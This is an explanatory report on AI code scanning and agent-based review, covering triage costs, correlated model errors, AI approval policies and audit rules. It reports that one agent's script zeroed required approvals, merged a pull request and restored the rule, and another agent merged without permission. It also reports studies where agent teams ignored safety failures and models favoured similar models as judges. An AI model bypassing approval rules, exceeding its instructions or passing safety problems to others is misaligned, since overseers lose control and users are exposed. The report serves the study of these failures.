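The Sentinel splits the repository into segments and gives them to helper agents, which check the code against the list. It then compares the results with those of earlier runs. If something is worse, it checks again, updates its memory and sends the security team a report with the exact lines. It can also write and run code to test its assumptions. The refund page would fail the check for the first property on the morning after the merge, whichever pull request caused the problem.

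Comparing runs can miss a flaw that was there from the start, though. If the receipts page already broke the first property on the first day, later runs would show no change. Someone should therefore check the first day's results against each property on the list.

### Updating outside packages

A package can become unsafe when someone publishes a flaw in it, even if the team's own code hasn't changed. A dependency scanner reports the flaw, but updating the package may break the website. McPeak says most security teams eventually hand this work to engineering, where it sits in a backlog.

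Anybump, Cursor's agent for updating vulnerable packages, first checks whether the application can reach the vulnerable code. If a flaw is in a package's image converter and the billing website uses only the package's text functions, the update is less urgent. If the application can reach the flaw, Anybump traces the code that uses the package, runs the tests and looks for breakage. It opens a pull request only after the tests pass. Once someone merges it, Cursor releases the new version gradually (a canary deployment) so that a fault shows up before it affects everyone.

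McPeak says Anybump has automated nearly all of Cursor's dependency patching, but doesn't say how many updates it has made or how many failed. The gradual release matters because an automated package upgrade at Spotify passed its checks and then failed in production. The reachability result can also go out of date. If a developer starts using the image converter next month, the team will need the update it put off, so the result should be recalculated whenever the code around the package changes.

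Claude Security can't fill this gap by scanning the packages themselves, because its terms limit customers to code they own and have the right to scan. This rules out other people's open-source projects.

### From thousands of findings to 99 reports

A scan of existing code can produce far more findings than anyone can handle. This autumn GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, ran a pilot named after MDASH on six open-source projects: AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. Wolf and Cochran (2026) say in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* that the pilot reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports, which the projects received privately. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than one raw finding in 20 became a report.

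A short news report in Chinese, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), describes how Microsoft and GitHub divided the work. A Microsoft security model scanned first, and GitHub Security Lab removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each remaining problem by hand and worked out a fix before contacting the project. This manual checking took about two days per project.

That makes 12 days for the six projects. Checking took about an hour per report if that means 12 days of one person's work, or nearly seven hours if all seven researchers worked on each project for both days. Both figures include time spent on findings that the researchers rejected. GitHub Security Lab also has a researcher check every report from its own audits, according to Zorz.

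Microsoft's earlier tests of MDASH suggested that reviewing its findings would take less work. On a private test program, the scanner found all 21 planted flaws with no false positives. It also found 96% of five years of confirmed flaws in one Windows component and all of those in another. But a real project lacks a test program's known set of flaws and obvious attacker, and it has duplicates, harmless bugs and code whose purpose isn't clear from the outside. The pilot's figures don't separate false findings from those discarded as duplicates or too minor to report, so we can't use them to calculate the scanner's precision.

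By November 15, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, but 41 of those fixes had not yet reached an official release. The other 44 flaws were still open, even though the projects had a confirmed problem and a suggested repair for each. A Netty maintainer told the pilot team that finding flaws is no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them depends on maintainers' limited time.

Other projects have the same trouble. SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026) reports that Athena, a coalition of about two dozen companies that repairs open-source software, had processed over 20,000 findings by June but had developed just over 2,000 patches. One patch can close several duplicate findings, so the gap is smaller than these figures suggest.

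Understanding a report seems to take longer than writing the fix. An ImageMagick maintainer says it takes 30 minutes to an hour per report. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, curl's lead developer Stenberg (2026) says it takes hours to days for curl, and that the repair is usually quick once someone has confirmed the flaw. Better reports take more of his time than bad ones, presumably because nonsense is easy to reject. He also finds that AI tools are good at spotting bugs but still weak at identifying which bugs are vulnerabilities.

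### One finding from triage to closing

The billing team's full scan reports a flaw in the receipts page. A security engineer confirms it with the two-account test, in which Kim asks for Lee's receipt and gets it. The engineer rates the flaw high severity on Anthropic's scale. A critical flaw would let anyone on the network read and change data without logging in, but this one requires a login and only lets users read data. The engineer assigns it to the payments team, which opens a pull request that adds the missing check.

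After that merge, Claude Security compares its open findings with the changed code and marks the repaired ones as fixed. It reopens a finding if it detects the flaw again, for example because a coding agent has copied the old page from another branch. GitHub leaves its AI Scan alerts open until the team runs a new scan, so a team that forgets will still see alerts for flaws it has already fixed.

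Whatever the product shows, the team should treat the finding as closed only when the two-account test passes on the main code.

Dismissing a finding needs more care than fixing it. Suppose the team dismisses a finding on a staff page as an accepted risk because only people in the office can open the page. Anthropic says dismissed findings don't reappear in later scans. If the company later opens the page to home workers, the reason for dismissing the finding no longer applies, but the finding stays hidden. It would be safer to give every accepted risk an end date and write the reason into the threat model, which people do revisit.

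### Why the repair needs its own review

Suppose a coding agent proposes this repair for the receipts page:

```python
receipt = load_receipt(request.args["number"])
require_customer(request.args["customer"])
return make_pdf(receipt)
```

This line calls the right function, and the team's Semgrep rule would accept it. But the visitor supplies `customer` in the address, so Kim can ask for Lee's receipt, add `customer=kim`, and pass the check. A test that repeats only the original attack might also pass, because Kim's old request leaves out `customer` and the page now refuses it. The correct line is `require_customer(receipt.customer)`, which uses the owner recorded on the receipt.

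A failed test seems to be a good reason to reject a repair, but a repair that passes still needs close review. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had maintainers review AI-written patches that had passed a benchmark's automated tests. The maintainers would not have merged many of them. In a small check, the tests rejected a valid patch for only 1 of 27 issues. The study covered ordinary bugs, not security flaws.

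Anthropic's product page, *Claude Security*, tells customers to review every patch before applying it, especially on critical systems. The patch should go through the same pull request process as any other change, and a code owner who knows what the affected page is for should review it. The reviewer should try at least one variation on the original attack and look for the same mistake on neighbouring pages. If the refund page has the same flaw as the receipts page, fixing only the receipts page shows an attacker who reads the change where to look next.

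### What the scanning costs

The best-measured costs come from Cloudflare, whose AI reviewers made 131,246 reviews of 48,095 pull requests in 30 days in spring 2026. Cloudflare reports that a review cost $1.19 on average, with a median of $0.98. The median review took 3 minutes and 39 seconds, and 99% finished within about 10 minutes. Each pull request was reviewed 2.7 times on average, because developers pushed fixes and got new reviews. The total cost was therefore about $3.25 per pull request, or about $156,000 for the month.

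These reviews covered code quality, documentation and speed as well as security, and the security agent used only about a tenth of the tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies charge. A scanner that looked only for security flaws could cost less, unless it read more of the code. Still, $1.19 is close to the $1.18 median that GitHub gives for the middle tier of Copilot's review, so it is a fair price for an estimate. With the billing team's 750 pull requests a week:

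```
750 pull requests × 2.7 scans × $1.19 = about $2,410 a week
```

Over a year that is about $125,000. The team can reduce this cost by scanning less often or covering fewer changes. The table assumes that 30% of pull requests touch risky paths such as logins, payments and permissions. Cloudflare always gives changes to security-sensitive files its fullest review, which averages $1.68, so the table uses that price for these pull requests. Its lighter review, for changes of up to 100 lines, averages $0.67.

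| What the team scans | Scans a week | Price per scan | Weekly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every push | 2,025 | $1.19 | $2,410 |
| The final commit of every pull request | 750 | $1.19 | $893 |
| Every push, risky paths only | 608 | $1.68 | $1,021 |
| The final commit, risky paths only | 225 | $1.68 | $378 |
| Every push on risky paths, the final commit elsewhere | 1,133 | $1.68 or $0.67 | $1,372 |

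Scanning only the final commit would save 63% if every review cost the same. The actual saving is smaller, because the first review of a change probably costs more than the average. Cloudflare's later reviews reuse text that the model has already processed, which is billed at a lower price. The team also can't know which commit is final until the change is about to merge, so it would have to scan at approval or in the merge queue. A developer who has moved on to other work would then get the warning late, and each repair would need another scan.

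Scanning only risky paths saves money but can miss flaws elsewhere. The invoice search, for example, might have been in a folder called `search`, which a list of risky paths could easily leave out. The option in the last row seems the best compromise, since it scans everything once before the merge and costs a little over half as much as scanning every push.

A newer model may cut the bill further. On SecPRBench, Claude Opus 5.5 cost $0.44 per change and GPT-6 luna cost $0.02. At those prices, the first row would fall to $891 with Opus or about $40 with luna. But Opus found 74% of the flaws, while luna found 55.5%. If 2% of the 750 pull requests contain a flaw, Opus would catch about three more each week for an extra $850, or roughly $300 per flaw. Almost any leak of customers' invoices would cost more than that. The benchmark used C, C++ and Rust, so a team writing Python should measure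 the difference on its own cases.

### What people's time adds

At the rate Cursor reported, 750 pull requests would produce about 50 findings a week. Assume that an hour of an engineer's time costs $100:

- At 5 minutes per finding, triage takes about 4 hours and costs $417.
- At 30 minutes, it takes 25 hours and costs $2,500.
- At an hour, it takes 50 hours and costs $5,000.

The last figure is more than the team's 40 hours of weekly review time, so the team would need more people. Five minutes is plausible when the developer wrote the code yesterday and the finding comes with a failing test. Findings in old code take longer to triage, because the code's author may have left. If the first full scan produced 200 findings and each took an hour, triage would take all of the team's review time for five weeks. That time is likely to cost much more than the scan.

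Scanning only the risky paths also reduces triage, but it can miss real flaws elsewhere. If those paths produced 35 of the 50 weekly findings, the team would no longer see the other 15. At 30 minutes each, that would save 7.5 hours a week, but any real flaws among them would go into the main code.

Full scans cost extra on top of these figures. Anthropic charges for the tokens that Claude Security uses, with no separate platform fee, though customers need an Enterprise plan. Administrators can set a spending limit and see the cost by day. Until December 31, eligible customers get up to $25,000 a month in free credit for at most two months, so it makes sense to run the large first scan before then and plan a budget from the smaller daily costs that follow. GitHub bills both pull request and repository scans in AI credits. If the budget has run out, it warns the user before a repository scan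 starts.

A linter costs almost nothing to run by comparison. Bandit and Semgrep took 77 seconds to check 1,355 files in the test by Pourleyli and colleagues. If the billing team repeated that whole scan on all 2,025 weekly pushes, it would use about 43 hours of computer time. At an assumed 50 cents an hour, that is $22 a week, or about a penny per push. But people also have to judge the warnings, which took 47 hours a week for static analysis in the earlier example, so a cheap tool with many false positives can easily cost more overall than an expensive one with few.

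### What to measure

Four figures are enough to show whether the scanning is worth its cost.

For each flaw that reached production, the team should record when it entered the code as well as when somebody found it. A first full scan will uncover years of old flaws in a week, and without the earlier dates it would look as if developers had suddenly started introducing more of them. The flaws that entered after the scanner was running show what it misses.

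**Time to repair** should run from the first report to the release that carries the fix, since customers remain exposed until then. It has to include open findings too. In the GitHub and Microsoft pilot, an average over the 14 released fixes would have left out the 85 flaws that still had no released fix.

A drop in **monthly precision** often follows a new AI model, a new kind of code or an outdated threat model. Pull requests and full scans should have separate precision figures, because one large scan would otherwise dominate the month's figure.

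**Cost per confirmed flaw** is the cost of scanning plus triage, divided by the number of real flaws. If the team scans every push and spends 30 minutes on each of 50 findings, it pays $4,910 a week. That is $123 per flaw if 40 of the findings are real, and $307 if only 16 are. The figure also rises when developers make fewer mistakes, because the same scans find fewer flaws, so it should never be the only reason to turn a scanner off.

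## What is gained and risked when agents check agents

A coding agent writes most of the billing team's 750 pull requests a week, and a scanning agent reads them. This arrangement is attractive because the scanning agent's capacity grows with the work. If the coding agent doubles its output, the team pays for twice as many scans, while its eight reviewers still have 40 hours between them.

At some companies, the gap is already far too large to close by hiring. Wang (2026) reports in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that the number of changes landing in Anthropic's main repository rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 in September. Spending 16 minutes on each change would take 8,000 hours a day, or the full working day of 1,000 people.

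An agent can also read every line of every change without tiring. But it can still be careless, as Opus 4.7 was when it returned empty reports in the Airbnb study.

### The argument for ending human review

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that teams should stop requiring people to review ordinary changes. It is a position paper with no new data, and its argument has three steps:

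1. Code review is meant to find defects, enforce style, spread knowledge and keep the team aware of changes. Agents can do all four more cheaply, the last two by writing explanations and documentation at each merge.
2. Having agents write code and people review it is a dead end. The code looks plausible, so reviewers wave it through, and the queue grows with the agents' output.
3. Developers at large companies spend 10% to 15% of their hours on review. As agents find more, fewer flaws remain that only a person would catch, but the person's time costs as much as before.

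Monperrus concludes that an independent agent should review agents' code, and that people should step in only when an agent is unsure or a change is risky.

The second step fits the evidence best. A reviewer with 3.2 minutes per change can't do much, and many reviewers in the Zurich experiments missed flaws that were visible in the diff. But Monperrus supports the claim that people rubber-stamp agents' code with a 2015 paper about Microsoft, which predates such code. Much of the evidence for agents' ability comes from a benchmark in which they fix bugs and pass tests, and METR found that maintainers would reject many such fixes. Agent reviews also take minutes, vary between runs, and leave a usable record only if the team saves one, though Monperrus calls them "instantaneous, deterministic, and auditable".

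The paper answers five objections:

| Objection | Monperrus's reply | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| An agent may miss a flaw and approve without comment | Require several independent agents to agree, and let them abstain | It depends on how much their misses overlap |
| A model may overlook the kinds of flaws it writes | Use models that specialise in security | Specialised tools had mixed results on SecPRBench |
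| Text hidden in a change can mislead an agent | Treat this as a major threat, since no defence fully solves it | It admits the gap |
| Judging a system's design takes a person | Do it in design documents and separate reviews | It works if the team actually holds those reviews |
| Somebody has to be accountable | Handle ethics when setting requirements, and send risky changes to people | Routine changes still have no named decision-maker |

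Monperrus would keep human reviewers for regulated code, major design decisions and changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen. The last exception is broader than it looks. The invoice export is wrong only because invoices are private, and an agent can't know that unless the threat model or the neighbouring pages show it. A team can't easily identify the changes that depend on an unwritten requirement, because anyone who had thought of the requirement could have written it down.

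### What people add

The best defence of human review comes from *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026), a study of 786 merged pull requests at Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software. Agents had a part in at least 84% of the pull requests. Manji, the company's technical lead, asked its two other engineers when their reviews had made a difference.

Both engineers said review mattered when they tested a change against something outside the diff. One ran an agent's tests five times and found that one test failed in three runs, although it had passed the official check. The same engineer spotted a wrong figure that would otherwise have passed as valid. They both thought review added little when they only read the diff or confirmed what the automated checks had already shown.

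Two people's recollections are weak evidence, but they support much of Monperrus's argument. They suggest that people are most useful for knowing what the result should look like and checking that it does. An agent could also have run those tests five times if somebody had thought to ask.

Review also serves to build shared understanding of the code across a team, according to Wang. An agent can write an explanation of every change, but this only helps if somebody reads it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of Claude Code's codebase, which is probably true of most large programs. But somebody on the billing team has to know who may see an invoice, or nobody can correct the threat model that the scanning agent relies on.

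There is a good case for no longer having people read routine changes line by line, but a much weaker one for giving up human judgement about what the application must protect.

### How much a second reviewer adds

Monperrus's first reply depends on reviewers missing different flaws. Suppose two scanning agents check changes that contain 60 flaws, and each agent misses 30% of them.

| | If their misses are independent | If the second misses 80% of what the first missed |
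|---|---|---|
| Flaws the first agent misses | 18 | 18 |
| Flaws both agents miss | 30% × 30% = 9%, or about 5 | 30% × 80% = 24%, or about 14 |
| Extra flaws the second agent catches | About 13 | About 4 |

The second agent costs the same and has the same recall of its own, 70%, in both columns, so testing each agent separately would not show whether the second one is worth having. The team has to count how many flaws the second agent found that the first one missed.

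The team can do this with its own test cases, but the estimate will be rough. If the first agent misses 12 of 40 known flaws and the second misses 8 of those 12, the overlap is 67%. The 95% interval runs from 39% to 86%, which is too wide to show whether the second reviewer is very useful or nearly useless.

The SecPRBench results show that real agents' misses are far from independent. Each of the eight models missed between 22% and 68% of the 265 flaws, and all eight missed the same 23. If their misses had been independent, the chance of all eight missing any given flaw would have been about 1 in 5,000, so together they would almost certainly have found every flaw.

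This doesn't prove that the models analyze code in similar ways, because some flaws, such as those spread across many files, are harder for any model to find. Either way, extra reviewers help the team least with the flaws that are hardest to find.

### Whether models make the same mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the overlap directly. They started from an existing measure called error consistency:

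```
k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

Two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. The score *k* is 0 if they agree no more often than two independent models with the same accuracy would, and 1 if they always agree. In the right-hand column of the table above, both agents find 64% of the flaws and both miss 24%, so they agree on 88%. Two independent agents with 70% recall would agree on 58%, so *k* is 0.30 / 0.42, or about 0.71. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to account for which wrong answer each model preferred, and how strongly.

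They then had nine models mark other models' answers to exam questions without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model right 67% of the time, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model 51%.

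Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If models' mistakes continue to become more alike, switching to another company's model will help less than it used to.

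These results come from older models answering exam questions. A scanning agent has an advantage over an exam marker because it can look things up and run code, but the favouritism is a concern wherever one model judges another's work by reading alone.

*Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) gives newer evidence from real code, taken from a developer's logs. The developer had Codex, Grok or Gemini review changes that Claude had already reviewed, and in 29 of 51 reviews the second model found at least one serious bug. One bug let a user read other users' files through a disguised file path, and another counted a refund twice. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

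The author admits that the numbers are rough. One large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews, some code changed between the first and second reviews, and Claude decided which findings were valid. A bigger problem is that the post gives no comparable figures for a second review by Claude. Cloudflare found that repeated runs of one agent also turn up new bugs, so a second Claude review would probably have found something too.

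GitHub's comparison of one model with two was fairer because both arrangements had the same budget. Adding the second model reduced the share of critical bugs missed from 38.7% to 33.8%, about an eighth. This improvement is useful, but it is much closer to the right-hand column of the table than to the left.

### A different model, a fresh context or a test

A team can make its second check more independent in three ways.

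The cheapest way to have one agent check another's work is to start a new agent with a fresh context, as the Claude Code team does before opening a pull request. Both agents have the same training, though, so they may independently make the same mistake. Measurements of how much a fresh context helps by itself are hard to find.

Using a different model can remove some of those shared mistakes. In paddo's trials, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four attempts at one coding task, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. On another task, every model failed. The trials tested how well models write code rather than review it, but they show why running the same model again may not help.

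A check that doesn't use AI is the most independent. The result of the two-account test for the invoice export depends only on what the application does. This is probably part of why Linux maintainers confirmed far more of the bug reports that came with one of ReproCue's demonstrations.

But a test can only confirm or rule out a flaw that somebody already suspects. If the same agent writes the code and the test, the test can also repeat the code's mistake. For example, an agent that wrongly treats invoices as public might write a test that passes when Kim receives Lee's invoice, so the flawed page would pass. A person should therefore decide what the test must show, even if an agent writes it.

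The billing team could sensibly use a fresh context for every check and a runnable test for every serious finding. It could use a second model only for changes to logins, payments and permissions. At the prices in the earlier cost estimate, having that model scan only the final commit of those changes would add about $378 a week, plus the time to triage its findings.

### When each agent leaves safety to another

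Reviewers can also fail because each assumes someone else is handling the problem. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Aligning AI Teams* by giving the same job either to one agent or to a team of one project manager and eight coding agents. All the agents ran on Anthropic's models, and every member of a team used the same one.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. The researchers designed the task so that no program could meet both goals, then looked at which one the agents sacrificed.

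The teams of agents let more sepsis cases go undetected than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and no more than about 5 points for two less capable models. In another task, building a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A software team therefore can't predict how a group of agents will behave from how one agent behaves, or from how the group did on a different task.

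Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because others could deal with it. On the sepsis task, agents in teams kept to their own parts of the program and ran the whole program less often, so they were less likely to notice that it missed patients. When they did notice, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. After the researchers accounted for these differences in testing, noticing and fixing, the average gap shrank from 24 points to 4. The link was weaker in the news task.

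Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers' instructions told them to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy combined two measures:

- The project manager made one agent the safety lead, with responsibility for the finished program and permission to change any file.
- Before dividing up the work, the project manager wrote a document setting out what the whole system had to do to be safe.

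The safety lead got the team to test and repair the program more often, while the document seems to have made agents more cautious in their own parts. Either one alone helped less consistently than the two together.

None of the tasks involved scanning pull requests, and a real team's goals aren't usually designed to conflict. The same thing could still happen if the coding agent leaves security to the scanning agent, while the scanning agent's instructions limit it to flaws in the diff. Nobody would then check whether two changes that are harmless separately together leave the refund page unprotected.

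Cursor's Invariant Sentinel comes close to the combined remedy because it checks the whole codebase daily against a written list of properties. A scanning agent shouldn't have permission to change any file, so its only authority would be to block merges or raise an alarm. Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test a lead with such limited powers.

### Letting AI approve a change

An agent that finds flaws gives people more to consider, but one that approves changes may replace the only other person who would have reviewed them. GitHub (2022) addressed this risk in its automated jobs by introducing a setting that stops them from approving pull requests. Without it, a developer could use a job to approve a change that no colleague had reviewed.

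Copilot's approvals, introduced in September 2026, let teams choose to take that risk. Every Copilot review now assesses whether the change is ready, but this assessment doesn't count toward the required approvals. Administrators have to separately enable approvals that count. According to GitHub, an enterprise can forbid these everywhere, an organisation can allow them for chosen repositories, and repository administrators can limit them to certain file paths.

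Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Copilot darf jetzt Pull Requests freigeben* that the rule requiring an approval counts approvals without checking that a person gave them. Copilot also skips logs, SVG images and files that list outside packages. GitHub's documentation doesn't make clear whether Copilot would approve a pull request that changed only those files, so Cornelißen suggests trying it in a test repository first.

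Cornelißen would let Copilot approve changes to documentation, tests and translations, but leave logins, payments and package files to people. Tests are the one doubtful item, because if an agent deleted the two-account test, the export page could later lose its ownership check without any test failing. Security tests should therefore need a person's approval too.

### Seats, paths and observe mode

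Claude Approvals, part of the Claude Ship beta that Anthropic released on November 23, gives teams finer control. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) describes three agents: Code Review looks for problems, PR Steward repairs failing checks and responds to comments, and Claude Approvals applies the team's policy. Anthropic designed PR Steward not to approve or merge anything.

The policy is a file in the repository. Each rule names some paths, states whether Claude may approve changes to them, and sets a number of seats, which is how many people have to approve. Using the format in Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, the billing team might write:

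```yaml
version: 1
mode: observe
rules:
  - purpose: "Claude may approve documentation."
    paths: ["docs/**"]
    verdict: { claude: approves, seats: 1 }
  - purpose: "Billing code and agents' instructions take two people."
    paths: ["billing/**", ".claude/**", ".github/**"]
    verdict: { claude: comments, seats: 2 }
```

If a pull request touches both documentation and billing code, the stricter rule applies. Claude reads the policy from the repository's default branch, so a developer can't use a pull request to loosen the rules that apply to it. Rules can also depend on facts such as the number of changed lines, or on a classifier, which is a model's answer to a question such as how risky the change is.

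The word "seats" is easy to misread, because the author can fill one. Two seats may therefore mean the author and one colleague, and one seat may mean that nobody else looks. A change can merge without review by another person in several ways:

| Setting | What can happen |
|---|---|
| The team hasn't made the Claude Approvals check required | A change can merge whatever the policy asks for |
| One seat | The author fills it, and nobody else has to look |
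| No seats, and a bot wrote the change | It merges without any person seeing it |
| GitHub requires one approval | Claude's approval can be the one that counts |
| Claude may approve, but no rule requires Code Review to pass | Claude can approve a change that neither a person nor an agent has reviewed |

The last row is the most surprising. Letting Claude approve doesn't start a review, so the team has to add a condition that Code Review passes first.

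Observe mode lets a team try the policy safely, because Claude posts the decision it would have made but approves nothing. Anthropic's *Claude Ship* suggests enforcing the policy once its decisions match those of the team's reviewers. This is a weak standard for security if the reviewers spend three minutes on each change, because an agent could match them by missing the same flaws. The team should also run the policy on pull requests with known flaws and see which ones Claude would have approved.

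Mawer (2026), in *Claude Approvals*, supports the idea but criticises Anthropic's permissive starter policy for not guarding the files that steer agents. An agent could then approve a change to its own or another agent's instructions. This is why the billing team's second rule covers `.claude/` and `.github/`. Mawer also recommends letting classifiers add reviewers but never remove them, because wrongly adding a reviewer to a documentation change takes a few minutes of a colleague's time, while wrongly removing one from a payment change may let a flaw reach customers.

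GitHub's rulesets can provide a second safeguard. Since 2025, they can require a set number of approvals from a named team for chosen files and folders (GitHub, 2025). If the payments team contains only people's accounts, requiring its approval for changes to `/billing/` means an agent's approval can't be enough.

### What fewer reverts can show

Anthropic's main evidence for this way of working comes from the team behind Claude Code, its coding tool. Claude writes about 90% of the tool's code. From June to September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share the team later reverted fell by more than 40%.

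Claude's review was one part of a larger process. A separate security review can block a merge, a classifier decides whether zero, one or two people must approve, and some paths always need a person. Changes then go to Anthropic's staff before other users. The team aims to merge most pull requests with at most one person involved, who can be the pull request's author.

paddo relays two other details. After one pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, the team limited its reviewer to three rounds before the author has to reconsider the change. It also turns past incidents into test cases, and keeps a change to the reviewer only if the score improves.

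The fall in the revert rate suggests that the team's extra speed didn't cause more obvious breakage per change. But the total number of reverts may have risen if the team merged many more changes. For example, reverting 5% of 1,000 changes would undo 50, while reverting 3% of 2,000 would undo 60. The models also improved over the summer, which may explain some of the fall. And because the team can turn off a faulty feature or repair it without reverting the pull request, some failures may not count as reverts.

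Reverts are an even weaker measure of security, because developers don't revert an access-control flaw that nobody has noticed. To show that the process is secure, Anthropic would need to report how many vulnerabilities entered the code before and after the change, including those found months later. The company warns that Claude Ship may miss security vulnerabilities.

Pogorelec describes a documentation fix that is better suited to AI approval. A customer had found a page about account keys confusing. An agent proposed a correction, Code Review found nothing serious, a documentation reviewer signed off, and the change passed Claude Approvals and merged that evening. A mistake there might confuse another customer, but it wouldn't expose anyone's invoices.

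### Approvals without a known approver

Path rules and seats work only if the team knows which accounts belong to people. Bashi AI required approval from someone other than the author, and from October 3 all 263 merges into its main branch, excluding routine bot updates, met that rule. For 71 of them, the only valid approval was one that an AI agent had submitted from Manji's account. In 57 of those 71, there were also signs that an agent had helped write the change.

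Manji sometimes decided to approve a change and asked an agent to pass that on, and at other times left the decision to the agent. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals by the technical lead. Manji kept no separate record, so nobody can now establish which of the 71 approvals were decided by Manji and which by an agent.

The shared account caused worse problems before October, when it could change the repository's rules as well as approve pull requests. In one case, an agent's script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a pull request, and restored the rule ten seconds later. In another, an agent merged two pull requests although it had been told only to research and report. Manji's team wrote 45 standing corrections for its agents during the study, but only 3 were fully backed by a technical control. The rest relied at least partly on agents following written instructions.

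Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and keeping approval credentials for people. On GitHub, an account that can open pull requests can also submit reviews, so the team also needs a rule that counts only people's approvals, such as requiring approval from code owners and listing only people in the CODEOWNERS file. Only people should be able to change the rules.

A person's approval can also carry a condition that GitHub doesn't enforce. One Bashi AI engineer approved two changes on condition that somebody fixed a problem first. GitHub counted both as full approvals, and both changes merged without the fix. A reviewer who has a condition should request changes instead.

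### What auditors and standards expect

Many companies require a second reviewer because they have promised someone else they would. This requirement, called separation of duties, is meant to stop one person from making and releasing a harmful change alone.

Under SOC 2, a common audit of how companies protect customers' data, a company should authorise, test and approve changes in a controlled way. Manji explains that it doesn't require review by two people. But if a company offers its approval records as evidence, an auditor will probably read each one as a person's decision. Manji thinks a company should disclose approvals that agents submit and keep a separate record of who made each decision. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached production, where an auditor could examine them.

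PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards, is more specific about manual review. Under requirement 6.2.3.1 in version 4, when a company manually reviews its own software before release, someone who knows code review and secure coding, and who did not write the change, must review it, and management must approve it. The limit to manual reviews suggests that a company may use automated review instead, but the billing team should ask its assessor before letting Claude or Copilot replace the reviewer it described in past audits.

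The source track of SLSA, a framework for protecting software from tampering, covers how code changes. The draft Manji cites requires two trusted persons to agree to changes on protected branches. On a plain reading, neither an author plus an AI approval nor two agents would meet that requirement. Under Claude Approvals, two seats could meet it if a different person fills each one.

Cornelißen advises finding the sentence in the contract, certificate or internal policy that describes review. The wording "an approval" may allow an agent, while "a second developer" probably doesn't. The person who made the promise should help decide whether to turn on AI approvals.

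### Who answers for a missed flaw

Suppose one agent writes the invoice export, another clears it, Claude approves it, and a customer downloads somebody else's invoices. The billing company would have to explain the leak to its customers. The companies that sell the agents have already warned that the agents make mistakes. GitHub, in documentation quoted by Cornelißen, advises customers to supplement Copilot's feedback with human review.

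A company can hold the author of a change responsible for it. The Claude Code team's rule is "You land it, you own it", according to Wang. This gives developers a reason to read a change before merging it. But it can be unfair if the developer followed a policy that didn't require further review, or if nobody had written down that invoices were private.

Responsibility would be clearer if teams divided it before anything went wrong. The developer who merges a change should answer for having checked what it does. The security team should answer for the threat model and the scanner's settings, and a named manager for the policy that decides which changes can merge without another person's review. After a missed flaw, the team can then work out which of these failed and fix it, instead of automatically blaming whoever merged the change.

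### Whether reviewers lose their skill

People can take responsibility for the agents' work only if they can still judge it, and there is some reason to worry that they may not be able to. One of the Bashi AI engineers usually reads a good part of each diff but not every line, has agents read the change, run the tests and draft the review, and then checks their findings. Checking the findings can catch false alarms, but it does little to reveal flaws the agents didn't report.

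None of this measures whether reviewers' skill is fading. Yu and colleagues found that people comment less on agents' pull requests over time, but this could be due to trust or lack of time. A reviewer who checks findings all day may also learn about kinds of flaws they would otherwise rarely see.

The billing team could test whether its reviewers still find flaws without the agent's help. Each week, they could read five ordinary changes before seeing any of the agent's findings, sometimes with a flawed pull request from the test collection among them. At 16 minutes each, this would take 80 of the team's 2,400 minutes. The test would need to run for several months, and reviewers might also find real flaws that the agent had missed.
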